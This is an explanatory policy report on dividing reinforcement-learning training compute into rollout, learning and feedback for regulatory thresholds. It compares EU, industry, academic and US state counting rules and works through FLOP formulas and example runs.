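# Dividing AI training compute into rollout, learning and feedback for safety thresholds

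## What training compute is and why a rule might divide it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to make an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Several laws on advanced AI, and some developers' own safety frameworks, use training compute as a trigger, meaning that extra duties begin when it reaches a set level. That level is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in US state laws on frontier models, such as California's and New York's.

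Both levels apply to total training compute. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train language models, uses compute for three activities. The model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update changes the model based on the scores. A rule could in principle count these separately and attach duties to one of them, though no law in force appears to do so.

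### Why regulators use a total

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU's level in the same week would take about 53,000 A100s, and more in practice, because no real training run keeps its chips at peak speed.

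Training compute is appealing partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, when nobody has yet tested the finished model. Outsiders can also check it without access to the model, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Most important, training compute has tracked capability. Researchers have measured regularities, known as scaling laws, in which more compute yields fewer errors in predicting text, and models with fewer such errors have tended to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that compute rises with cost, so the duties fall on rich companies, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. They recommend using total compute as a first filter for choosing which models deserve closer testing, while calling it a crude proxy for capability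 and an even cruder one for risk.

They would also have counted only pre-training, the first large run on general data, and left out post-training, which is all the training that comes after. One reason was that fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the pre-training figure, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. That reason no longer holds. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with the earlier paper, estimated that post-training made up roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. They said they would not have expected such a shift a year before.

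### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is to add up the multiples of 3 from 1 to 40. The answer is 273. The model being trained, called the policy, receives the question and writes, say, eight solutions. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the solutions differ. Three arrive at 273, four contain an addition error, and one leaves out 39. Each attempt is a rollout, and the operations used to write the attempts are *rollout compute*. Groups of 8 or 16 are usual, according to *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), while SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* mentions hundreds of attempts at a single question.

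Next, each attempt needs a score. For this problem, a short program can compare the final number with 273 and return 1 or 0, which takes negligible compute. A program like that can't grade a legal memo or an essay, so the developer may use a judge model, which reads and grades every attempt. Some judges are reward models, which are trained to grade, and others are general language models given grading instructions. A process reward model grades the intermediate steps of a solution. All the operations used for scoring are *feedback compute*, short for reward-feedback compute.

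The training software then updates the policy. Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common open method, it compares each score with the group's average, which here is 3/8, or 0.375. The three correct attempts score 0.625 above the average and the five wrong ones score 0.375 below it. The software runs the attempts back through the policy and calculates how each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) affected the chance of producing them. It then changes the parameters to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The compute used for this update is *learning compute*. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy and new problems.

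The three amounts need not rise and fall together. If all eight attempts had reached 273, each score would have equalled the average and the policy would have learned nothing from the group, although the developer would still have used compute to generate eight rollouts. This happens often. In one coding run by Chen and colleagues, the policy solved 55% of the problems on every try. In another, the system launched more attempts than it needed and threw away 60% of them, mostly because the policy's long answers took such uneven times to finish. That second run used 192 chips to generate attempts and 64 to learn from them. This three-to-one ratio suggests that generation can use a lot of compute, although chip counts are a poor guide to FLOP because chips sit idle and run below peak speed.

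The most uneven splits between rollout and learning compute come from outside language models. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues give about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP for generating a move and 10^11 for training on it, a ratio of 540 to 1.

In pre-training, nearly all the compute is learning compute. The model reads existing text and predicts each next token, and the right answer is the token that comes next. It doesn't have to generate attempts, and the scoring is a negligible part of the same calculation. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article that the research group Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind, puts pre-training at 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Total training compute was therefore close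 to learning compute at that time.

### Two meanings of "evaluation"

AI researchers use the word "evaluation" both for scoring attempts during training and for testing what a model can do. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) uses both senses. It counts "reward evaluation" as part of training compute and uses "downstream evaluation" to mean giving trained models standard maths tests.

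Training and evaluation can use identical operations. A developer who wants to know whether a finished model can add up the multiples of 3 might ask for eight attempts and score them with the same checking program used in training. If the developer uses the scores to update the policy, generating the attempts is rollout compute and scoring them is feedback compute. If the scores only go into a table for people to read, both steps are *evaluation compute*. The European Commission (2025) makes a similar distinction in its guidelines on the AI Act, which let developers exclude purely diagnostic tests from their totals.

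A rule on "evaluation spend" would be seriously ambiguous, because "evaluation" could mean either feedback during training or testing for dangerous abilities. Suppose the rule placed extra duties on any developer whose evaluation spend passed 10^24 FLOP. One company uses twice that amount on judge models during training and almost nothing on safety tests. Another trains with simple checking programs and uses twice the limit on testing. The duties would fall only on the first company if "evaluation" meant feedback, and only on the second if it meant testing, which would give the second company a reason to test less. A legislator who wanted more testing might instead make the figure a minimum, but if "evaluation" meant feedback, the first company would meet it without running any safety tests.

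### Where the three-way split comes from

Wilhelm and Kao, of the Technische Universität Berlin, appear to be the only people who have proposed dividing reinforcement-learning compute into these three parts. They write the total as search plus learning plus reward, where "search" means rollout. They propose that research papers report the three amounts along with the total, so that readers can see how the compute was used. They do not attach a legal duty to any of these amounts.

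Existing and proposed rules divide compute differently. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of threshold rules, finds that every existing regime bases its duties on training compute and none on inference, the running of a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four specify limits, which the paper's table sorts into total training compute, post-training compute and processing speed, with no category for rollout or feedback.

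One developer has already published part of such a split. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for legal and other professional work, gives a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. Reinforcement learning accounts for 44% of that total, which excludes the original training of the openly available model the developer started from. The chips that ran judge models are listed in separate rows and account for 5.6% of the total, assuming they were as busy as the training chips. The rows marked "train" combine generating attempts with learning from them, so a reader can find the feedback compute but cannot separate rollout from learning.

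### Arguments for dividing the total

Two runs with the same total compute can be quite different kinds of training, and a regulator who saw only the totals could not tell them apart. Wilhelm and Kao trained small language models on maths problems under matched compute budgets and looked for the division that earned the highest training reward. The best runs of a 3-billion-parameter model put about 72% of the compute into learning when simple programs did the scoring, but about 44% when a process reward model did. Part of that drop is accounting, as they point out, because running the reward model uses part of the fixed budget.

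FLOPs also differ in how much they improve a model's skill. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have led to almost no improvement. o1 also writes more before it answers, so training does not account for the whole gain. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules based on the scale of pre-training become less effective if progress comes from elsewhere. A breakdown of training compute would at least let a regulator see where a developer had moved its effort.

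Feedback compute could also serve as a warning sign. A developer who uses a lot of compute to judge a model's attempts is probably training it on work that no simple program can check, and good judging may be what makes the model skilled at that work. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". If they are right, heavy use of feedback compute could indicate that a model's abilities are about to grow fast.

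It is reasonable to guess that using more compute for feedback makes a model more capable, but there is little evidence for this so far. In Wilhelm and Kao's experiments, the best model trained with a process reward model solved 71.4% of 500 test problems, against 70.8% for the best one trained with a simple right-or-wrong check. That is a difference of three problems, which could easily be chance. These were small models trained on short budgets, and a larger experiment might come out differently. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a much larger case, is evidence against the guess. By Epoch AI's account, it went from 10% to 71% on a hard competition-maths test over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek scored its attempts with fixed rules and no judge model, so its feedback compute was close to zero, and a threshold on feedback compute would have missed one of the steepest documented gains in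 the field.

### Arguments against

A single compute total already requires one disputable boundary, between computation that counts and computation that does not. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition a regulator adopts creates an incentive to design training that complies on paper but defeats the rule's purpose. They recommend counting by default any computation that contributes directly to changing the final model. Dividing the total into rollout, learning and feedback keeps the original boundary and adds new ones between the three categories.

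Relabelling compute would not be hard. Suppose a developer close to a limit on feedback compute uses a judge model to read and grade each solution. The developer could instead have the policy grade its own solution at the end of each attempt. Much the same reading and grading would then count as rollout, and feedback compute would fall towards zero. Total compute would barely change, so a rule on the total would give developers no reason to make the switch.

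A divided total is also harder to verify. Records of chips and running time cover everything that happens on the hardware, whatever the training method, which is much of why outsiders can check a total. But as Erben and colleagues observe, these records can't show what particular operations were used for. To confirm a split, an inspector would need to know what each program was doing, which is the kind of proprietary detail that compute thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary. The total is also still useful. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, expects frontier abilities to keep appearing among the developers who use the most compute.

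The categories are easy to confuse, even in the only worked-out version of the split. Wilhelm and Kao give reward its own term in the sum, but the rollout formula in their appendix multiplies the number of generated tokens by the parameters of the policy and the reward model together. Read literally, this counts the reward model's compute as rollout, and the total counts it twice if the reward term also includes it. This happened even though they had no compute limit to stay under and nothing to gain from confusing the categories.

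## Deciding which computation counts

A developer has to determine the total compute before dividing it, and the published rules give different totals for the same training. They differ on whether to count attempts that the software discards and the judge models that score the rest. They also differ on whether to count work done before or alongside the training, such as producing synthetic data (training material written by an AI model) or running unsuccessful experiments.

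### The EU's rule

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model matches the most advanced ones if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, among other duties. The article doesn't define "cumulative", but Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, partly clarifies it. The recital includes computation for any work meant to make the model more capable before its release, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples.

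An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a fuller answer. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that contributes directly to updating its parameters.

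Rollout compute easily falls under that rule, although the annex never mentions it by name. Its closest passage is about synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate 100 to find those 10. The same reasoning applies when the software drops a group of attempts because they all got the same score, since the developer had to generate the group to find out that the scores were identical.

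The European Commission also lists compute that developers may leave out. They needn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public data. They may also leave out purely diagnostic tests, research that improves the model only through what people learned from it, and recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results in memory. Developers also needn't count the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, or of the "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another.

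Training a reward model is exempt, but the annex has no entry for running one during reinforcement learning. Running it most likely counts, because its scores guide every update and so contribute to what the policy can do. The Commission has not confirmed this, and a developer with a large judge model would have an incentive to read the exemption more broadly.

The Commission uses a narrower count for a lower threshold. It generally treats a model as general-purpose, with some basic documentation duties, once the model's training compute passes 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For this threshold, a developer counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". One model can therefore have two totals, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts towards the larger but arguably not the smaller. It is also debatable whether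 an attempt contributes "directly", since it only supplies material for the update that changes the parameters.

It is unclear whether the Commission has since revised this text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose models. But the 10^23 criterion it describes is the one from 2025, and the 2025 document is dated 18 July, so at least one of the 2026 dates may be a mistake.

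The level of the trigger is being discussed more openly. Article 51 provides for the Commission to amend it, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models would probably pass the existing level within months. A broader counting rule also puts more models above the same level.

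### A test for borderline techniques

Erben and colleagues belonged to a pool of outside experts who gave the Commission input on its guidelines. They propose a test for any technique whose status is in doubt: the computation counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Rollouts count because of the second question. A policy generates its attempts with its current parameters, and after enough updates it would generate different ones. Erben and colleagues apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, whose games against itself were useful because they matched its strength at the time. The games would have been much less useful for training a different program. The search behind each move therefore counts, along with the update, which takes far less computation.

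Most synthetic data fails both questions. A set of maths exercises written by one model can train any number of others, so Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to write it, just as nobody counts the effort behind a human-written book. They also have practical reasons. An inspector can't easily tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. If this compute counted, a company that generated its data in-house would also report a higher total than one that bought the same data. They acknowledge, though, that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recital.

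They also worried about filtering. A developer might keep the best of 10 samples or the best of 100, so two identical samples could take very different amounts of compute to produce. The Commission counts every sample generated, which avoids having to calculate the compute behind each one but requires the developer to keep records of the samples it discarded.

When a judge model is fixed, Erben and colleagues count only the compute used to run it. If the judge and the main model improve by training against each other, they also count the compute used to train the judge. This happens in a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces fakes and the other learns to spot them. The study isn't fully consistent about fixed judges, since a worked example on preference training treats a judge's ratings as reusable data.

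Discarded attempts are even harder to classify. The study's guidance lets developers leave out computation whose outputs never feed into an update of the released model, which seems to cover attempts that the software discards. But its list of techniques that count includes active learning, meaning choosing training data based on the model's current performance, and dropping problems that the policy always solves is a form of that. In Chen and colleagues' run that discarded 60% of its attempts, counting them would make rollout compute 2.5 times as large, if they were as long on average as the ones it kept.

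Erben and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They had little insight into how developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and they thought firm guidance would need more technical detail than companies had published.

### From the narrowest rule to the broadest

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* in 2024. The brief is now mainly of historical interest, but several of its recommendations match the European Commission's guidelines. Both count every operation equally, even though chips run low-precision operations faster. Both also exclude recomputation and discarded experiments, though the Commission words the second exclusion more carefully.

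The brief has no rule for attempts, judge models, synthetic data or evaluation. It does give each model its own total if the developer trained the models separately and never together, even when one product uses them all, as in the Forum's example of a chat model with a safety filter. By that logic, the compute used to train a separate judge would not count toward the policy's total, but the principle doesn't determine where to count the compute used to run the judge.

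Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call the Forum's exclusions loopholes. They would count all the compute a developer spends in making a model, because developers can get around a narrow rule by moving work into whatever it leaves out. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, a figure that left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. They would also count failed branches and repeated rounds of testing, since developers often train several versions and release the one that tests best.

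Casper and colleagues allow two main exemptions. One is for open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model and then leave out the compute used to train it. The other exemption is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or testing for national-security dangers. A developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. That report would be a natural place to separate rollout, learning and feedback, although Casper and colleagues don't suggest this.

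### How the rules compare

Casper and colleagues mostly state general principles, so many entries in their column follow from their instruction to count everything. "No rule" means the document doesn't cover the item.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Count under the general rule | Count | No rule | Count |
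| Discarded attempts | Count, by analogy with synthetic data | Unclear | No rule | Count |
| Judge inference (running the judge) | Probably count | Count for a fixed judge, with one conflicting example | No rule | Count |
| Judge training | Exclude | Exclude, unless judge and policy train against each other | No rule | Count |
| Synthetic data | Count if private, exclude if public | Exclude if reusable | No rule | Count, unless free and open from others |
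| Evaluation | Exclude if purely diagnostic | Exclude, by the two-question test | No rule | Count, except tests done only to reduce risks to society |
| Abandoned experiments | Exclude if they helped only through what people learned | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Recomputation | Exclude | No specific rule | Exclude | Count |

A hypothetical project shows how far apart the totals can be. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of compute for pre-training, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses 1 unit to update the policy, 1 to generate the attempts used in the updates, 0.5 to generate attempts that the software dropped, and 0.5 to run the judge. Generating private synthetic data uses 1.5 units. The developer also uses 0.5 units to train the judge, 0.5 to test the model's capabilities, 2 for abandoned experiments, and 1 for recomputation.

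Under the Commission's rule, the total is 10.5, just over the EU trigger, assuming running the judge counts. The test proposed by Erben and colleagues gives 8.5, or 9 with the dropped attempts, both below the trigger. Casper and colleagues would get 14.5.

The proportions also depend on which computation counts. Rollouts make up 14% of the Commission's total and 10% of the broadest one. Feedback compute is 0.5 if it covers only running the judge, and doubles if a regulator also counts training the judge.

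The largest conflict in this example is over abandoned experiments, where the Commission's position is a little awkward. It counts the 90 samples that a developer rejects to find the best 10. But if the developer trains ten versions of the whole model and releases the best, the developer could argue that the other nine contributed only "lessons learnt by humans", which the Commission exempts, even though they served much the same purpose as the rejected samples. Casper and colleagues avoid the problem by counting all ten versions. A company's total then depends on how it separates one model's development from its general research, a distinction they accept will always be partly unclear.

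Evaluation compute is also hard to classify. A developer may test a dozen saved versions of a model and release the highest scorer. Those tests update no parameters, so Erben and colleagues' questions would exclude them. It's less clear that the tests are "purely diagnostic", as the Commission requires, because the developer used the results to choose which version to release.

The rules also differ on safety training. Casper and colleagues would let a developer exempt training that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable. If the developer used reinforcement learning for this, it could exclude the compute for attempts, scoring and updates from the total. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques often improve capability too, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission has no such exemption,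 and this training updates parameters, so it counts in the EU.

The method for counting compute in combined models can change the total by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer builds a new model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. By default, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25 plus any further training. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the weights that go into the combined model, giving 10^26.

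The same passage covers models that start from existing weights. Casper and colleagues would let *Thomson* leave out the original training of its starting model if someone else had provided that model for free. The European Commission's cumulative count would include that training. However, whether a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties at all depends on a separate Commission test, set at one third of the original model's compute.

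### Epoch AI's criticism

Epoch AI argues that existing compute rules cover pre-training and post-training but miss other work that makes models more capable. It discusses distillation, synthetic data and reward models. The Commission's text supports only part of this argument.

Distillation uses compute in three steps: training the teacher, running it to produce outputs, and training the student on them. Epoch AI says rules typically count only the student's training. Distillation can save a developer a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters, and took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission explicitly exempts the teacher's training, so Epoch AI is right about the step that usually uses the most compute. Running the teacher probably counts in the EU, because it contributes to the student's capabilities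 and no exemption mentions it.

There are reasons to leave out the teacher's training. If a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and all of it counted toward each student, every student would exceed the EU trigger, however small or weak it was. Dividing the amount among the students would be difficult because nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of a student's skill came from the teacher. But the exemption makes the total a less reliable guide to capability, and distillation is common among leading developers. Meta, for instance, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one.

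Epoch AI notes that the criticism about synthetic data doesn't apply to the EU. It did apply to President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. For phi-4, a small model trained on an unusual quantity of synthetic text, generating the data came to about 25% of the pre-training budget. A share that large could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Epoch AI's published estimates also leave out synthetic data generation, so they may be lower than totals calculated under the Commission's rule.

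Newer methods are harder to classify. The developer of Kimi K2 had models generate whole training environments, including tasks, tool descriptions and rubrics for grading answers. The Commission's general rule is broad enough to cover this, but its worked example deals only with samples that a developer trains on directly, not with rubrics, which are used to score answers.

Epoch AI says that the compute used to train and run reward models is invisible to regulators. In the EU, this is true of training but probably not of running. The uncounted training compute may be substantial, since a developer might generate millions of responses to train a reward model. Leaving it out also gives developers a way to lower their totals. A small reward model with a lot of training may grade as well as a large one with less, and it takes less compute to run. A developer could therefore shift compute from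 running the reward model to training it, which would reduce the counted feedback compute without changing the quality of the feedback.

### US state laws

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, has a much shorter counting rule. The compute counted toward its 10^26 threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike Recital 111, it mentions reinforcement learning by name. That would ordinarily be read to include both the attempts and their scoring, since reinforcement learning requires both. The statute doesn't divide the process further, and it has no equivalent of the Commission's annex settling whether discarded attempts or a judge's training count. Synthetic data that a developer generated beforehand is harder to fit into the statute's wording.

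The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

### How much a developer may leave out

Developers can't measure training compute exactly even when they know what counts, so the rules allow some approximation. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples are small computations within the model, such as those of the network that decides which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token. The brief doesn't present the 5% as permission to omit a whole stage of training.

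Erben and colleagues would let a developer certify that all the techniques it had not tracked in detail came to less than 20% of the total, although the regulator could still ask about any of them. They chose 20% because ordinary estimates are about that uncertain. The two usual methods, one based on hardware and one on the model's size, differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A geometric mean of the two differs from either by about 18%, which they rounded up. Under this allowance, a developer who tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total of almost 1.13 × 10^25, which is above the EU trigger.

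The European Commission makes no such allowance for untracked techniques, but it accepts a reported total if, in the developer's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of it. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. The developer must document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

Margins of this size are tolerable for checking whether total compute has passed a round number, but they are far too wide for dividing that total into parts. Post-training was about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's compute, so Erben and colleagues' allowance might have left nearly all of its rollout, learning and feedback untracked. In *Thomson*, judge models took 5.6% of the total, so a 30% error in the total would be more than five times the compute that a limit on feedback would cover.

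## Calculating each category from parameters and tokens

A developer can calculate rollout, learning and feedback compute separately and add them up, instead of dividing a total. The inputs are the size of each model and the number of tokens it processed. Erben and colleagues call this the parameter-based approach. They prefer hardware records for checking a total, but a developer can't use those records to separate the three categories.

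### Where the 2 and the 6 come from

A language model consists mostly of large grids of parameters. To process a token, the computer turns it into a list of numbers and runs the list through one grid after another. For each parameter, it does one multiplication and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. A grid with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so it takes 2 million FLOP per token. Running a token through the whole model, called a forward pass, takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Some papers count a multiplication and addition together as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database of AI models, counts them as two because chip makers usually do.

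Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter affected the result. This requires two more calculations at every layer, each about as large as the layer's forward pass. The first finds how much to change the layer's own parameters, and the second carries the error back to the previous layer. Together they take about 4N FLOP per token, which brings the total for a training step to about 6N. If a developer freezes some parameters, the computer can skip the first calculation for them, so Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token for each frozen parameter instead of 6.

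N should include only active parameters. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger model in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), is a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.02 trillion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. Using the total for N would overstate its compute by a factor of about 24.

Some parameters add no FLOP, because a model converts tokens into numbers by looking them up in a table. Epoch AI gives the example of the first transformer, from 2017, whose tables hold 62 million of its 210 million parameters. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP, while doubling the full parameter count would give 4.2 × 10^8. The choice of which parameters to count can matter more in newer small models. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compares four models trained by reinforcement learning to act as sellers. The largest used 13.3 times as much compute per step as the smallest when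 counted by "effective" parameters, but 6.0 times when counted by total parameters.

### The three formulas

These rules give one formula for each category:

- Rollout = 2 × policy parameters × tokens generated
- Learning = 6 × policy parameters × tokens trained on, plus 2 × policy parameters × the same tokens for each reference-model pass
- Feedback = 2 × judge parameters × tokens the judge reads and writes

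A model writes one token at a time and needs one forward pass for each. It stores intermediate results, so it doesn't need to reprocess earlier tokens. Reading a token also takes one forward pass, so the feedback formula counts tokens read and tokens written the same way.

The 6 in the learning formula includes a forward pass, even though the policy already ran one when it generated the attempt. The backward pass needs intermediate values that the generation software doesn't keep. Developers often use separate programs for generation and training, as Xiaomi does, and the training program runs each attempt through the policy again.

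A reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before reinforcement learning began. It processes each attempt so that the training software can penalise the policy for drifting too far from its starting point. The copy is as large as the policy, so each pass adds 2N per token and raises learning compute by a third. Developers don't always use a reference model. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study of how to divide reinforcement-learning budgets, Cheng, Xie and colleagues got their most stable training on hard problems without this penalty, though they kept it for easy ones.

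### An example run

Suppose a developer trains a policy with 50 billion active parameters on 1 million prompts. The policy generates 16 attempts at each prompt, averaging 8,000 tokens per attempt. A judge model with 200 billion active parameters processes every attempt and generates a 1,000-token assessment. The developer trains once on every attempt and runs one reference pass over it.

The policy generates 16 million attempts, or 1.28 × 10^11 tokens. The judge reads all of those tokens and generates another 1.6 × 10^10, so it processes 1.44 × 10^11 in total.

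| Category | Calculation | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 2 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.28 × 10^11) | 1.28 × 10^22 | 11% |
| Learning | (6 + 2) × (5 × 10^10) × (1.28 × 10^11) | 5.12 × 10^22 | 42% |
| Feedback | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.44 × 10^11) | 5.76 × 10^22 | 47% |
| Total | | 1.22 × 10^23 | 100% |

Excluding pre-training, the total is a little over 1% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Feedback is the largest category, even though the judge generates only an eighth as many tokens as the policy, because the judge is four times the policy's size and uses most of its compute to process input.

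The number of prompts has no effect on the shares. For every token in an attempt, the policy uses 2N to write it and 8N to learn from it, including the reference pass. The judge uses 9N, because it is four times as large as the policy and processes nine tokens for every eight that the policy writes. The ratio of rollout to learning to feedback is therefore 2:8:9. Changing it requires a different judge, assessment length, or rule for choosing which attempts to train on.

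Papers that use these rules would still give different figures for the policy's part of this run. *BREAD* (2025), on combining reinforcement learning with expert solutions, counts 6N per token for ordinary GRPO, with no separate term for generating the attempts, which gives 3.84 × 10^22 FLOP. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds 2N for generation, which gives 5.12 × 10^22. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also adds 2N for the reference pass, which brings the total to 10N per token, or 6.4 × 10^22. The highest figure is two-thirds above the lowest, and none of the three includes the judge.

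### Changing the judge or dropping attempts

Small changes to the example run alter the shares a great deal. The table gives amounts in units of 10^22 FLOP.

| Version | Rollout | Learning | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1.28 (11%) | 5.12 (42%) | 5.76 (47%) | 12.16 |
| Program tests replace the judge | 1.28 (20%) | 5.12 (80%) | near 0 | 6.40 |
| Policy grades itself | 1.28 (16%) | 5.12 (65%) | 1.44 (18%) | 7.84 |
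| Half the attempts dropped after scoring | 1.28 (13%) | 2.56 (27%) | 5.76 (60%) | 9.60 |
| Half the attempts dropped before scoring | 1.28 (19%) | 2.56 (38%) | 2.88 (43%) | 6.72 |

Replacing the judge with programs removes almost half the total. Rollout and learning don't change in this version, but their shares nearly double.

When the policy grades its own attempts, a second copy of it replaces the judge, reading each attempt and writing the assessment. The copy has a quarter of the judge's parameters and processes the same number of tokens, so feedback compute falls by three-quarters.

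If the software drops half the attempts, the compute saved depends on whether it drops them before or after the judge scores them. Groups in which every attempt got the same score can only be dropped after scoring, so learning compute halves but feedback compute stays the same. Attempts that ran too long can be dropped before the judge reads them, which halves both learning and feedback compute. A developer may also want to replace the dropped attempts. To train on 16 million attempts after dropping half, the policy would have to write 32 million. If the software dropped them after scoring, the total would rise to 1.92 × 10^23, still split 13%, 27% and 60%.

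*From Rollouts to Recipes* (2026) describes a more selective version of this. After the policy has attempted a problem several times, the software chooses how to train on it. Problems with mixed results get an ordinary GRPO update. For problems that the policy failed but could plausibly solve, it is trained to imitate good answers. Problems it would learn little from are skipped. By the paper's formula, this method uses 46% less compute than plain GRPO with eight attempts per problem. All of the saving comes from learning, so rollout's share of the total rises from 25% to 46%, even though the policy generates no more text.

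The rollout share can be much higher for hard problems. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, each try at a problem takes 2ND, where D is the number of tokens, and a training update on the correct solution takes 6ND. Rollout and training use equal compute at three tries. If a problem takes 100 tries, rollout makes up 97% of the compute for that solution.

### What the formulas leave out

The 2N rule omits most of the computation in attention, the step that combines each token with the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. For this model, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The 6–7% gap is small, but they recommend a more detailed formula if most training moves to texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

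Some reinforcement learning has already reached that length. Xiaomi's attempts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, because the policy was working through long coding and office tasks. By Epoch AI's formula for attention layers, a token with 65,000 others before it takes about 5.3 × 10^10 extra FLOP in MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The 2N rule gives 8.4 × 10^10, so attention adds more than 60% to that figure halfway through such an attempt, if the attempt is one unbroken text. The model is designed to limit attention compute, with 60 of its 70 layers attending only to the last 128 tokens. If all 70 attended to the whole text, attention would take more than four times as much compute as the 2N rule counts.

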